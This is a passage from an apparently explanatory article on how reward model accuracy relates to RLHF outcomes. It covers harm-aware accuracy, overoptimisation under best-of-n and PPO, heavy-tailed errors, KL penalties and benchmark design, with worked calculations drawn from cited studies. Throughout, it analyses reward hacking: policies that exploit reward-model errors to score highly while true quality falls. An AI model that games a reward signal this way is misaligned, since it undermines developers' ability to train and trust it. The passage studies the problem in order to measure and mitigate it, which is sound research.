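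The reward model's accuracy is only 67% by the formal definition, because it gives the same score to two responses that differ in quality. Its reward variance also starts lower than the true reward's, at 0.19 against 0.69. Learning under the true reward is slow because the variance collapses during training.

The benefit takes time to appear. For roughly the first nine units of training time, the policy trained on the true reward does better because it quickly learns to avoid the bad response. The benefit also depends on how likely the best response is at the start. If its initial probability is one in a million, the policy still needs more than 300,000 units to find it, even with the mediocre response marked down. Training on the true reward would bring the policy to a reward close to 0.8 within a few dozen units. A developer who had to stop early would therefore be better off with the accurate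 scores.

Researchers knew about the trap before anyone connected it to reward models. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) called it the softmax gravity well in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) shows that a softmax update can raise an inferior action's probability more than the best one's, and can even lower the best one's, and it describes update rules that avoid this. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) keeps the softmax but changes how much each response contributes to the update, depending on the response's advantage and how improbable it is. An error that helps under the standard update might therefore have no effect, or do harm, under another algorithm.

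### What the theorem covers

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay grows without limit as the best response's starting probability, p, shrinks. Training on the true reward takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13), while training with the mediocre response marked down takes at most another constant times p^(−1).

The ratio of these guaranteed times grows far more slowly, as p^(−1/13). Making the best response a million times rarer multiplies the ratio by only about 2.9. The conditions are also narrow. For true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best response must start with a probability below about one in a million, and the bad responses must have a combined probability between 4% and 8%, so the policy already writes the mediocre response more than 90% of the time. The result also assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps and no KL penalty.

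Training can also stall outside these conditions. In the paper's simulations, the mediocre response started with a probability of 50% and the best with 5%, 10% or 15%, and training stalled in the same way. It stalled for longer when the best response was rarer. Estimating the gradient from sampled responses gave similar results.

Spillover between responses can reverse the conclusion. If the features of the best and mediocre responses point in opposing directions, raising the probability of the mediocre response lowers that of the best one, and for some starting policies training never exceeds the mediocre response's reward. If their features are similar enough, learning the mediocre response also makes the best one more likely. In one such case, Shang and colleagues prove that marking the mediocre response down keeps the policy from ever approaching the best achievable reward, so the same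 error changes from beneficial to harmful. The proof assumes the best response has a longer feature vector than the mediocre one, so it doesn't cover every pair of similar responses. Still, a mediocre and an excellent answer to the same prompt often share much of their wording and content, which makes it hard to say how many of a real reward model's errors are beneficial.

### Harmful errors, including one that accuracy misses

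The most familiar harmful error is scoring a bad response above the best one. Training then pushes the policy toward the bad response, and a policy that learns to produce it gets a high score but a low true reward, which is called reward hacking.

A bad response can also harm training without outscoring the best response, if it is more probable than the best response and scores above the policy's average. Suppose the scores are again 1, 0.8 and −1, but the middle response has a true reward of −0.9, which makes it almost as bad as the last. The reward model orders all three pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. Training still follows the same path as before, and the policy writes almost nothing but a bad response for hundreds of units of time.

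Developers can create this problem themselves by choosing to give partial credit. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, on prompts that each carried two instructions, such as starting with a verb and beginning each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When one instruction was much easier for the starting policy, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easy one. When only responses that followed both were rewarded, the policy learned both instructions in half of the runs. In the other half it learned neither, because it happened to write too few fully correct responses. When both instructions were about equally easy, the two schemes tended to work equally well. On some pairs of unequal difficulty, however, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed. For tasks that the policy almost never gets fully right,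 Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting with partial credit and then switching to all-or-nothing rewards did better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues use the categories to adjust pairwise accuracy. In their harm-aware accuracy, an item with one chosen response and one or more rejected ones counts as correct if

highest score of a rejected response < max( score of the chosen response, policy's average score )

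Scoring a rejected response above the chosen one therefore does no harm if all the rejected responses score below the average of the policy's own responses. Suppose the chosen response scores −2 and the rejected one −1. The item passes if the policy's responses average 0 and fails if they average −1.5. The researchers estimated this average by sampling ten responses per prompt from the starting policy. The same reward model gets different results for different policies, as intended.

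The rule counts some harmful errors as correct. If the chosen response is excellent but the reward model scores it below the average, training will make that response less likely, yet the item still counts as correct as long as the rejected responses also score below the average. A reward model that scored every test response below the policy's own responses would get 100%. Preference labels only rank responses, so the measure can't be used to distinguish an excellent chosen response from one that is merely the better of two poor ones.

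Weighted versions of both measures count an item more when the policy is likely to write its responses. The weights depend on the policy's probability for each response, which is extremely small for long responses, so the researchers use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, π(y|x)^(1/length). This makes the weights manageable but also much more even than the theory implies. For example, if two 200-token responses have geometric means of 0.5 and 0.4, the policy is about 2 × 10¹⁹ times as likely to write the first, but the first gets only 1.25 times the weight.

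To test the measures, the researchers trained four policies with each of 13 public reward models, using RLOO for two passes over about 9,800 UltraFeedback prompts. They averaged three runs per combination and used ArmoRM as the gold reward. They computed every version of accuracy on 500 of the training prompts. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure and the rise in the gold reward, calculated from the paper's published figures and rounded to one decimal.

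| Policy | Accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Weighted accuracy | Weighted harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The adjustment helps on the two Llama policies. On OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it makes almost no difference unless combined with the weights. On Qwen it changes nothing, because the untrained base model's responses score so low that rejected responses almost never fall below their average. The two measures are identical on Qwen for ten of the 13 reward models. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations stay below 0.4 and are sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 0.8, so the improvement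 on the Llama policies is also uncertain.

The results are equally mixed for a developer who picks the top-scoring reward model. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B scores highest on ordinary accuracy for every policy. Choosing it gives up 26% of the best available improvement on the larger Llama policy, 18% on the smaller one, 16% on OLMo and 3% on Qwen. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scores highest on harm-aware accuracy for the two Llama policies and OLMo. It is the best choice for both Llama policies, but on OLMo it raises the share given up from 16% to 22%.

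None of the measures predicted the worst failures. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward ranked in the middle of the 13 reward models on both accuracy (83%) and harm-aware accuracy on the smaller Llama policy (85%). Yet training with it lowered that policy's gold reward by 1.9, while the other 12 reward models raised it by 0.3 to 0.5. A GPT-4 judge preferred the trained policy's response to the original policy's less than 1% of the time. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward also made Qwen much worse, but it improved OLMo more than any other reward model did. The policies may have drifted towards kinds of responses that the test pairs, which came from UltraFeedback, didn't include, but the published figures can't confirm this.

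The researchers found similar overall trends with another gold reward, with another set of prompts, and with the GPT judge in place of the gold reward. But neither accuracy nor harm-aware accuracy correlated noticeably with the judge's win rates for the larger Llama policy. The most accurate reward model, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, led to that policy's lowest win rate, 65%, and the least accurate, RM-Gemma-2B, led to its highest, 77%.

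### Errors that stop being benign

Harm-aware accuracy uses the starting policy to classify errors as harmful or benign, but training changes the policy. An error that was benign at the start may therefore become harmful, depending on why it was benign.

Scoring errors are fairly safe when the response's score is below the policy's average. With exact gradients on a single prompt, the average never falls, so a response that starts below it stays below it, and its own contribution to the gradient keeps pushing its probability down. This is less certain in real training, where updates for one prompt also affect others, sampling adds noise, and raising the probability of one response can also raise that of a similar, below-average one.

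The effect of a scoring error on a rare response can grow during training. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* notes that softmax policy gradient eventually reaches the best policy for the score it maximises, although this can take exponentially long. If a bad response has the highest score, unlimited training will therefore lead the model to produce it, however improbable it was at the start. The response has little effect on training at first, but its effect grows as it becomes more common.

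Shang and colleagues' own guarantee for such errors has a time limit. Suppose the reward model is wrong by at most Δ on a set of rare responses, and no feature vector is longer than B. Up to time T, the trained policy stays within a distance ε of the one that the true reward would have produced, provided the rare responses have a combined starting probability of at most

2ε / ( Δ · exp(10 · B² · T) )

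The distance here is the largest difference in the probability that the two policies assign to any set of responses. For Δ = 1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is about 5 in a million at T = 1 and about 1 in 100 trillion at T = 3. The bound assumes the worst case at every step, so trouble is probably rarer than this in practice, but it shows that whether an error is benign depends on the amount of training.

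The effect of an error also depends on whether it is random, like the flipped labels in Wen and colleagues' experiment, or systematic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) studies verifiers, programs that mark a response as right or wrong. Suppose a verifier randomly passes a share ρ⁺ of wrong responses and fails a share ρ⁻ of correct ones. The average reward for a correct response then exceeds that for a wrong one by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ instead of 1. All advantages are multiplied by this factor, so learning slows but keeps its direction. A systematic error might be to pass every response that contains a certain phrase. The paper calls such an error exploitable only if the policy produces the trigger, in this case the phrase, often enough for training to reinforce it. A trigger that is too rare at the start of training can become common enough later.

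Experiments with random errors agree with the first half of this argument. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained policies to write code using unit-test verdicts that were sometimes flipped at random. The best average test score during training was 0.892 with the false-pass and false-failure rates both at 5%, and 0.869 with both at 30%, though the advantages are less than half as large at 30%. The score fell to 0.781 with both rates at 50%, where the verdict carries no information about correctness. These results come almost entirely from single runs, and the paper warns against reading them as a general preference for false passes or false failures.

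*The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a low enough average error on test data guarantees that a learned reward model will lead to a good policy, even in the worst case. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic test distributions on which a reward model achieves that level and still leads to a poor policy, mainly because optimisation moves the policy towards responses that were rare in the test data. A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. A developer could recompute harm-aware accuracy at later checkpoints to look for errors that have become relevant, but only after starting the training run that the measure was meant to help plan.

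## Accuracy and the loss of quality under heavy optimisation

Optimising harder against a reward model usually improves the responses at first. Beyond some point, their true reward often stalls or falls while the reward model's score keeps rising, an effect called overoptimisation. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates, and stronger optimisation can exploit rarer errors. Pairwise accuracy counts an error only as often as it appears in the test pairs, so it can give these rare errors little weight.

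Suppose the true rewards of a policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except that one response in 1,000 has a flaw that lowers its true reward to −3. A reward model scores the flawed responses above all the others and orders the rest perfectly. About 0.2% of random pairs contain a flawed response, so the model's accuracy is about 99.8%. The table shows what best-of-n returns.

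| n | Chance that the pick is flawed | Average true reward of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.7 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.0 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 1.5 |
| 1,024 | 64.1% | −0.8 |

The result peaks near n = 70 and ends up worse than taking a single response at random. In a test set of 3,000 random pairs, about six would contain a flawed response.

### Gold-reward curves that rise and fall

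Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the effect carefully. The policy in their main experiments had 1.2 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They plotted the gold reward against x, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R(x) = x · (α − βx)

PPO: R(x) = x · (α − β log x)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constant α sets how steeply the curve first rises, and β sets how strongly it bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at x = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and returns to zero at x = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of 4, or n of about 150, and returns to zero at a divergence of 16, or n of about 24 million. The PPO curve peaks at x = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues note that the PPO formula probably fails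 near x = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The best-of-n formula was chosen from data up to n = 1,000 and still held when tested up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from the same reward model than smaller ones did, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

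DPO and similar methods show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward and found that the formula used for PPO also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length changed the curves but didn't stop the decline in quality.

Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever combination of model size and training data produced it. Their results at best-of-1,000 weakly supported this. If the hypothesis held generally, a developer could estimate robustness from held-out loss without optimising anything. But the reward models they tested shared an architecture and a source of labels, so they probably made similar kinds of errors, which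 may not be true of reward models from different developers.

### How much of a score gain is real

Wen and colleagues worked out what accuracy would imply about overoptimisation if the errors were pure noise. In their model, a response's score is its true reward plus an independent error:

r = g + z

Both g and z follow normal distributions, g with variance σr² and z with variance σ². A high score can come from a high true reward or from a lucky error, in proportion to the two variances. If a response scores s points above the average, its true reward is on average d · s above the average, where

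d = σr² / (σr² + σ²)

So d is the share of a score gain that is real. Wen and colleagues express accuracy as an integral, describe the resulting equation as too complex to solve analytically, and plot the relation numerically. The relation does have a closed form, which is not in their paper but takes a few steps to derive.

The correlation between g and r is √d. For two independent responses, the difference in true reward and the difference in score are also normal, with mean 0 and the same correlation. The reward model orders the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. By a standard result, two such variables with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. Therefore

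accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√d)/π

d = cos²(π · accuracy)

| Accuracy | Share of the score gain that is real (d) | Share of a perfect reward model's gain (√d) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The last column is the best-of-n result for random errors from the earlier discussion of rankings. It is larger than d because noise also inflates the scores. When σr = σ = 1, accuracy is 75%. Best-of-16 then raises the score by 2.50 and the true reward by 1.25, half as much. A perfect reward model would raise the true reward by 1.77.

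In this model, the true reward rises in fixed proportion to the score, however hard one optimises. Gao and colleagues make the same argument and conclude that their falling curves must have another cause. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn to favour length, and the policy may then write answers so long that extra length no longer helps. On their reading, noise lowers the initial slope α, while failures on unfamiliar responses produce most of β. If so, accuracy on ordinary pairs is a better guide to α than to β.

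Wen and colleagues compared the model's predictions with their own best-of-n results and found reward models that lay well off the predicted line. The gold reward hardly dropped as n increased when the gold model had been trained on uncorrupted labels, but nearly all the gold reward curves eventually fell when it had been trained with 15% of its labels flipped, although some of the pairings had similar accuracy.

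Pairwise accuracy can't explain such a contrast, because two reward models agree on the same share of pairs whichever of them serves as gold. The result of optimisation depends on which model supplies the scores, because optimisation searches for that model's errors. Some curves fell in an experiment built on random label flips, so noise in the training labels evidently doesn't guarantee that a reward model's errors behave like independent noise.

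### Measuring the gap between the curves

One response is to measure the curves themselves. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, reduce them to a single number, the degree of overoptimisation γ. They fit Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula twice, once to the gold reward, giving a curve f(x), and once to the reward model's own score, giving g(x). Then

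γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx

where both integrals run from 0 to the strongest optimisation tested. A γ of 0 means that the two curves coincide. If the errors are normal noise and both curves use the same scale, f is d times g, and γ equals 1/d − 1. That is 1 at 75% accuracy and 0.11 at 90%.

Because γ compares areas, it can be the same for curves with different shapes. Suppose the score rises as g(x) = x up to best-of-1,024, where x is about 2.4. Gold rewards of 0.5x and x(1 − 0.308x) both give γ = 1, but the first rises steadily to 1.2, while the second peaks at 0.8 around n = 37 and falls to 0.6. A developer who plans to optimise hard would want to look at the curves as well as γ.

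Kim and colleagues tested γ on mathematics, where a correct final answer is an undisputed measure of quality. They used 14 open reward models, some of which score whole solutions and others each step. Two policies generated 1,024 solutions to each of the 500 problems in MATH500, a standard test set. For each problem and reward model, they checked the answer in the highest-scoring solution. In a second version, they replaced the answer check with scores from the reward model that had performed best at best-of-64.

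γ closely tracked the results of both best-of-64 and PPO on MATH500 and on 390 translated problems from Chinese college entrance exams. For PPO, γ accounted for more than 70% of the variation among reward models, much more than existing benchmark scores did. An r² of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84 in absolute value, and with 14 reward models the 95% interval for that correlation runs from 0.55 to 0.95.

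On MATH500, γ is partly calculated from the best-of-64 result it is meant to predict, because the gold curve that defines γ includes n = 64 on the same problems. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for γ, and the exam problems and the PPO runs are better tests. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because few other tasks have an answer key that can stand in for the true reward.

Measuring γ requires no policy training, but it takes over 500,000 inferences per reward model, compared with fewer than 6,000 to score both responses in each of RewardBench's 2,985 trios. Kim and colleagues therefore compared sixteen designs for a test that would predict γ while needing fewer inferences. One design had a correlation (r²) of almost 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with the PPO results, while another reached more than 0.83 with PPO. The researchers conclude that benchmark designers should use γ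 as a tool rather than the end goal, since a test that matches γ perfectly may be overfitted to one optimisation method. The advice is sensible, but with 14 reward models the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be due to chance.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Even 1,024 responses per prompt will rarely reveal an error that affects one response in a million. Such errors help explain why a reward model with a low average error on test data can still lead to a poor policy, the result mentioned earlier from *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

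This can happen even with a KL penalty. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's responses has a true reward of −1 but a score of 1, and the rest have a true reward and a score of 0. The average error on these responses is only 0.002. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the bad response by exp(1/β), where β is now the strength of the KL penalty. At β = 0.2 the factor is 148, and the policy writes the bad response 13% of the time. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and it writes the bad response 96% of the time.

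The rarity of a bad response gives little protection. To reach a probability of one half, the response must outscore the others by β · log(1/q), where q is roughly its starting probability. At β = 0.1, that lead is 0.69 for a response that starts at one in 1,000 and 1.38 for one that starts at one in a million. Going from the first case to the second makes the average error a thousand times smaller but only doubles the lead that the bad response needs.

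### Errors with heavy tails

In that example, bringing out the bad response at least takes the policy a long way from its starting point. With some distributions of scores, even a tiny movement is enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Formally, X is heavy-tailed if

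exp(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

They prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero there is a policy that reaches the target within the limit. Their construction raises the probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t. These responses score at least t, so together they contribute at least c to the average, however high the threshold. The KL cost is roughly

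(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(X > t) )

For a heavy-tailed distribution, this goes to zero as t grows. The table uses c = 1 and compares a heavy tail, P(X > x) = x⁻³ for x above 1, with a light one, P(X > x) = exp(−x). Its values include the small correction for the remaining responses.

| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding it under the new policy | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
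| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In every case, the average score rises by between 1.0 and 1.5. With the heavy tail, the policy can achieve this by changing one response in 1,000, while barely increasing the KL divergence. If the extreme scores come from errors, the average true reward hardly changes, because nearly all the responses stay the same. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They stress that such policies are possible, but that training may not find them. They also note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem.

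Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how heavy the tails of a reward model's scores are. If the scores are normally distributed and a developer replaces each score r with exp(r), the new scores are heavy-tailed, but every pair keeps its order. Accuracy and best-of-n results therefore stay the same, but the results of training with a KL penalty could change completely.

The evidence suggests that reward model scores have light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. The distribution of its scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens was less clear. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found scored only about 1.9 above the average and was so improbable that writing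 it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A stronger search might still find a more extreme sequence.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Gao and colleagues instead saw gold rewards fall, so light tails don't explain their result. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on the true reward, so the features that earn undeserved points also make a response worse.

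A dependent error can do damage even if it averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true rewards are standard normal. The reward model scores responses exactly if their true reward is below −1 or above 1, and adds normal noise with variance 4 to the rest. Its pairwise accuracy is about 70%. The average true reward is 0.74 among responses that score above 1, but only 0.32 among those that score above 4, because mediocre responses with large positive noise outnumber the excellent ones. The paper gives the limit as 0 as the threshold rises. The correct limit appears to be 1, approached only at extreme scores, whereas gains under independent noise are unlimited. For the same accuracy, the normal-noise formula would give d = 0.35 and predict no decline.

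### KL penalties, early stopping and more data

The usual defence is to keep the policy close to its starting point, either by adding a KL penalty or by ending training early. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, the two had the same effect on the gold reward. The penalty made training settle sooner, but at a given KL divergence it raised the proxy's score without changing the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

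Early stopping works only if the developer knows when to stop, and the proxy's score can't be used to decide this because it keeps rising after the gold reward peaks. The developer also can't reuse one method's KL limit for another. For best-of-n, the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, while in PPO without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. PPO needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold reward was plotted against the proxy's score instead of KL divergence, although PPO reached a higher peak.

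*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* asks how the limit should depend on the amount of preference data. For M comparisons and a KL limit of K, it proves that the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so the policy can't do better than pick the best of these 2pM. Once K exceeds this term, a larger limit brings no further guaranteed benefit.

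The limit on KL divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons justifies raising it by only about 0.7. The formula doesn't give the limit's value, because p is a stylised quantity that nobody can measure directly. The paper's proof of what is achievable uses the expected true reward given the data as the score, so gains in score are real on average and the true reward levels off instead of falling. If the true reward does fall, that indicates that the reward model's scores differ from the expected true reward given its data.

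To test the prediction, the researchers trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that each could reach with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For the smallest reward model with noise-free labels, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for one based on log M and only 57.1% for one based on M. Returns clearly diminish, but these results can't distinguish between the two logarithmic formulas. For the two larger reward models, √(log M) fit better. When noise changed about a third of the labels, the pattern persisted with a slightly worse fit. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates KL-penalised training. The paper leaves actual policy training and human preferences to future work.

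A developer can also periodically collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model, so that the policy moves a shorter distance against each version. Gao and colleagues calculate that k equal rounds would add β · x · log k to the final gold reward under PPO, where β is the constant in their curve. This assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up. Retraining leaves α unchanged, so on their interpretation it doesn't recover the gain lost to noise.

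Changing the reward model itself may also help. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build the score from a small number of non-negative factors to discourage the model from relying on superficial features. On test pairs whose rejected responses had been deliberately made longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.49 for a standard reward model and 0.12 for theirs. In best-of-n tests, they report that the standard model led to overoptimisation as the KL divergence rose, while their model's scores stayed in line with the gold reward.

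The evidence from policy training is more mixed. Duan and colleagues trained two policies with PPO and tested them on eight benchmarks. With the new design, the average of the individual scores they publish rose from 67.5 to 75.0 for one policy, but only from 62.1 to 62.3 for the other. Both rises are smaller than the paper's own averages imply. The new design also raised ordinary accuracy, from 68.8% to 74.2% on held-out pairs for one small model, so a developer choosing by accuracy would also have picked the more robust reward model in this case.

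## How the choice of prompts and responses changes the score

A small reward model from the OpenAssistant project ranked 95% of pairs correctly on one set of mathematics solutions and 20% on another. Kim and colleagues used the same problems and wrong solutions in both tests, but replaced the correct solutions written by people with versions by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A score of 20%, far below chance, means that the reward model responded to some feature of the text that was associated with the correct solutions in the first set and the wrong solutions in the second.

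The formal definition of accuracy allows for this, because it averages over pairs drawn from a distribution D. A score therefore describes a reward model and a set of pairs together. Suppose the chosen response's lead over the rejected one varies normally with a standard deviation of 1. Being correct adds 0.25 to the average lead, and being the shorter response adds 1. The accuracy is then

Φ(0.25 + b)

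where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and b is 1 if the chosen response is shorter, −1 if it is longer and 0 if the lengths match. This comes to 89%, 23% and 60%, although the reward model is equally good at recognising a correct answer in all three cases.

### Sixteen tests on the same problems

Kim and colleagues built sixteen test designs from the MATH500 problems and ran 14 reward models through each. They calculated how well each design's scores predicted γ, their measure of the gap between a reward model's score and the true reward under best-of-n. The table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that the scores account for, for eleven of the designs. "Mixed models" means that the solutions came from randomly selected language models, ranging from Gemma 7B to GPT-4o.

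| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Scoring | r², MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | r², Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, human | 1, GPT-4 without RLHF | One pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1, human | 1, mixed models | One pair | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1, GPT-4o rewrite | 1, GPT-4 without RLHF | One pair | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 1, GPT-4o rewrite | 1, mixed models | One pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 1, GPT-4o rewrite | 3, one GPT-4o answer in three styles | Must beat all three | 0.21 | 0.07 |
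| 1, GPT-4o rewrite | 3, mixed models | Must beat all three | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 1, GPT-4o rewrite | 9, mixed models | Must beat all nine | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 1, GPT-4o rewrite | 9, mixed models | Average over 9 pairs | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 3, one GPT-4o answer in three styles | 3, one GPT-4o answer in three styles | Average over 9 pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 3, mixed models | 3, mixed models | All right above all wrong | 0.94 | 0.84 |
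| 3, mixed models | 3, mixed models | Average over 9 pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The first row is the design that the original RewardBench uses for mathematics. Its scores give almost no information about γ or the solutions that the reward models select. OpenAssistant's reward model tied for third of the 14 on this test, but best-of-64 with it solved only 26% of the problems, the lowest result. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores each step of a solution, came eleventh on the test, but best-of-64 with it solved 53%, the second-highest result. It also gave the best PPO policy of the ten that the researchers trained from MetaMATH-Mistral-7B. In the fourth row's design, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B comes first and OpenAssistant's model comes eleventh.

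Kim and colleagues trace part of the problem to length. The human solutions average 219 tokens because people leave out steps they do in their heads, while the machine-written ones spell out the steps and average 407. A reward model can therefore sort the pairs by length without checking the mathematics, which raises its score if it favors short solutions and lowers it if it favors long ones. GRM-Llama3-8B preferred a correct human solution to a wrong one from the mixed models only 28% of the time, but 69% of the time when GPT-4o had rewritten the correct solutions.

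The rewriting also changed the wording and layout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Rewriting the correct solutions helped little while the wrong ones still came from GPT-4 without RLHF, and changing only the source of the wrong solutions also helped little. The large improvement came when both the correct and the wrong solutions were ordinary machine-written ones.

Even with only 14 reward models, the improvement in r² from 0.03 to 0.82 is too large to attribute to chance. Fisher's method gives a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.94 for the higher value and an upper limit of about 0.4 for the lower one. Differences as small as 0.92 versus 0.94 could be due to chance.

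### Several wrong answers from several models

The source of the wrong solutions mattered even when they were all machine-written. When one model wrote them all, r² for MetaMATH-Mistral-7B ranged from 0.50 with Gemma 2 27B to 0.75 with Mixtral 8x7B. Drawing them from several models gave an r² of 0.82, and a second draw with another random seed gave almost exactly the same value.

Collecting several different wrong answers works much better than restyling one. Three versions of one wrong solution (concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown) gave an r² of 0.21, compared with 0.92 for three wrong solutions from different models. The restyled versions usually contain the same mathematical mistake, so a reward model that misses it in one version is likely to miss it in all three. Kim and colleagues measured the variety of each set as one minus the average cosine similarity of the responses'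 embeddings (numerical summaries of their meaning). By this measure, the wrong solutions from different models were nearly five times as varied as the restyled ones.

Variety may not explain the whole difference. GPT-4o is also much stronger than the two policies, and the researchers describe its wrong answers as artificially incorrect. Mistakes that a strong model makes on request may differ from those a weaker policy makes on its own, and a reward model has to detect the weaker policy's mistakes during best-of-n.

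Increasing the number of wrong answers from one to nine raised r² from 0.82 to 0.94, but most of this gain came from the stricter scoring rule. r² was only 0.85 when the score averaged over the nine pairs instead of requiring the correct answer to beat all nine wrong ones. The strict rule resembles best-of-n, where one overrated wrong answer is enough to displace the correct answer, and γ comes from best-of-n results.

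The strict rule correlates less closely with the PPO results than the average does, with an r² of 0.74 against 0.83. Both designs use the same three correct and three wrong solutions per problem and differ only in how they calculate the score. A guessing model would satisfy the strict rule once in 20 problems. For best-of-64 the order is reversed, with 0.94 for the strict rule and 0.87 for the average, calculated from the scores in the paper. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO depends more on a stable training signal than on exact ranking. This fits the earlier analysis of policy gradients, though the difference may be due to chance.

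All sixteen designs concern high-school mathematics. Kim and colleagues extended the work on a small scale to coding and safety, with nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling, using three good and three bad responses from several language models. In coding, this design predicted the best-of-16 results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench, a benchmark described below. In safety, its rank correlation with the results was above 0.6, but r² was not significant, and the results came from GPT-4o-mini's judgments on 200 prompts. There is little evidence so far that the findings hold for open-ended writing or conversation, where there is no answer key.

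### Testing substance against style

Some benchmarks deliberately vary the style of the responses. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave a score of 4.48 to the correct answer, 4.47 to a version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of that wrong answer.

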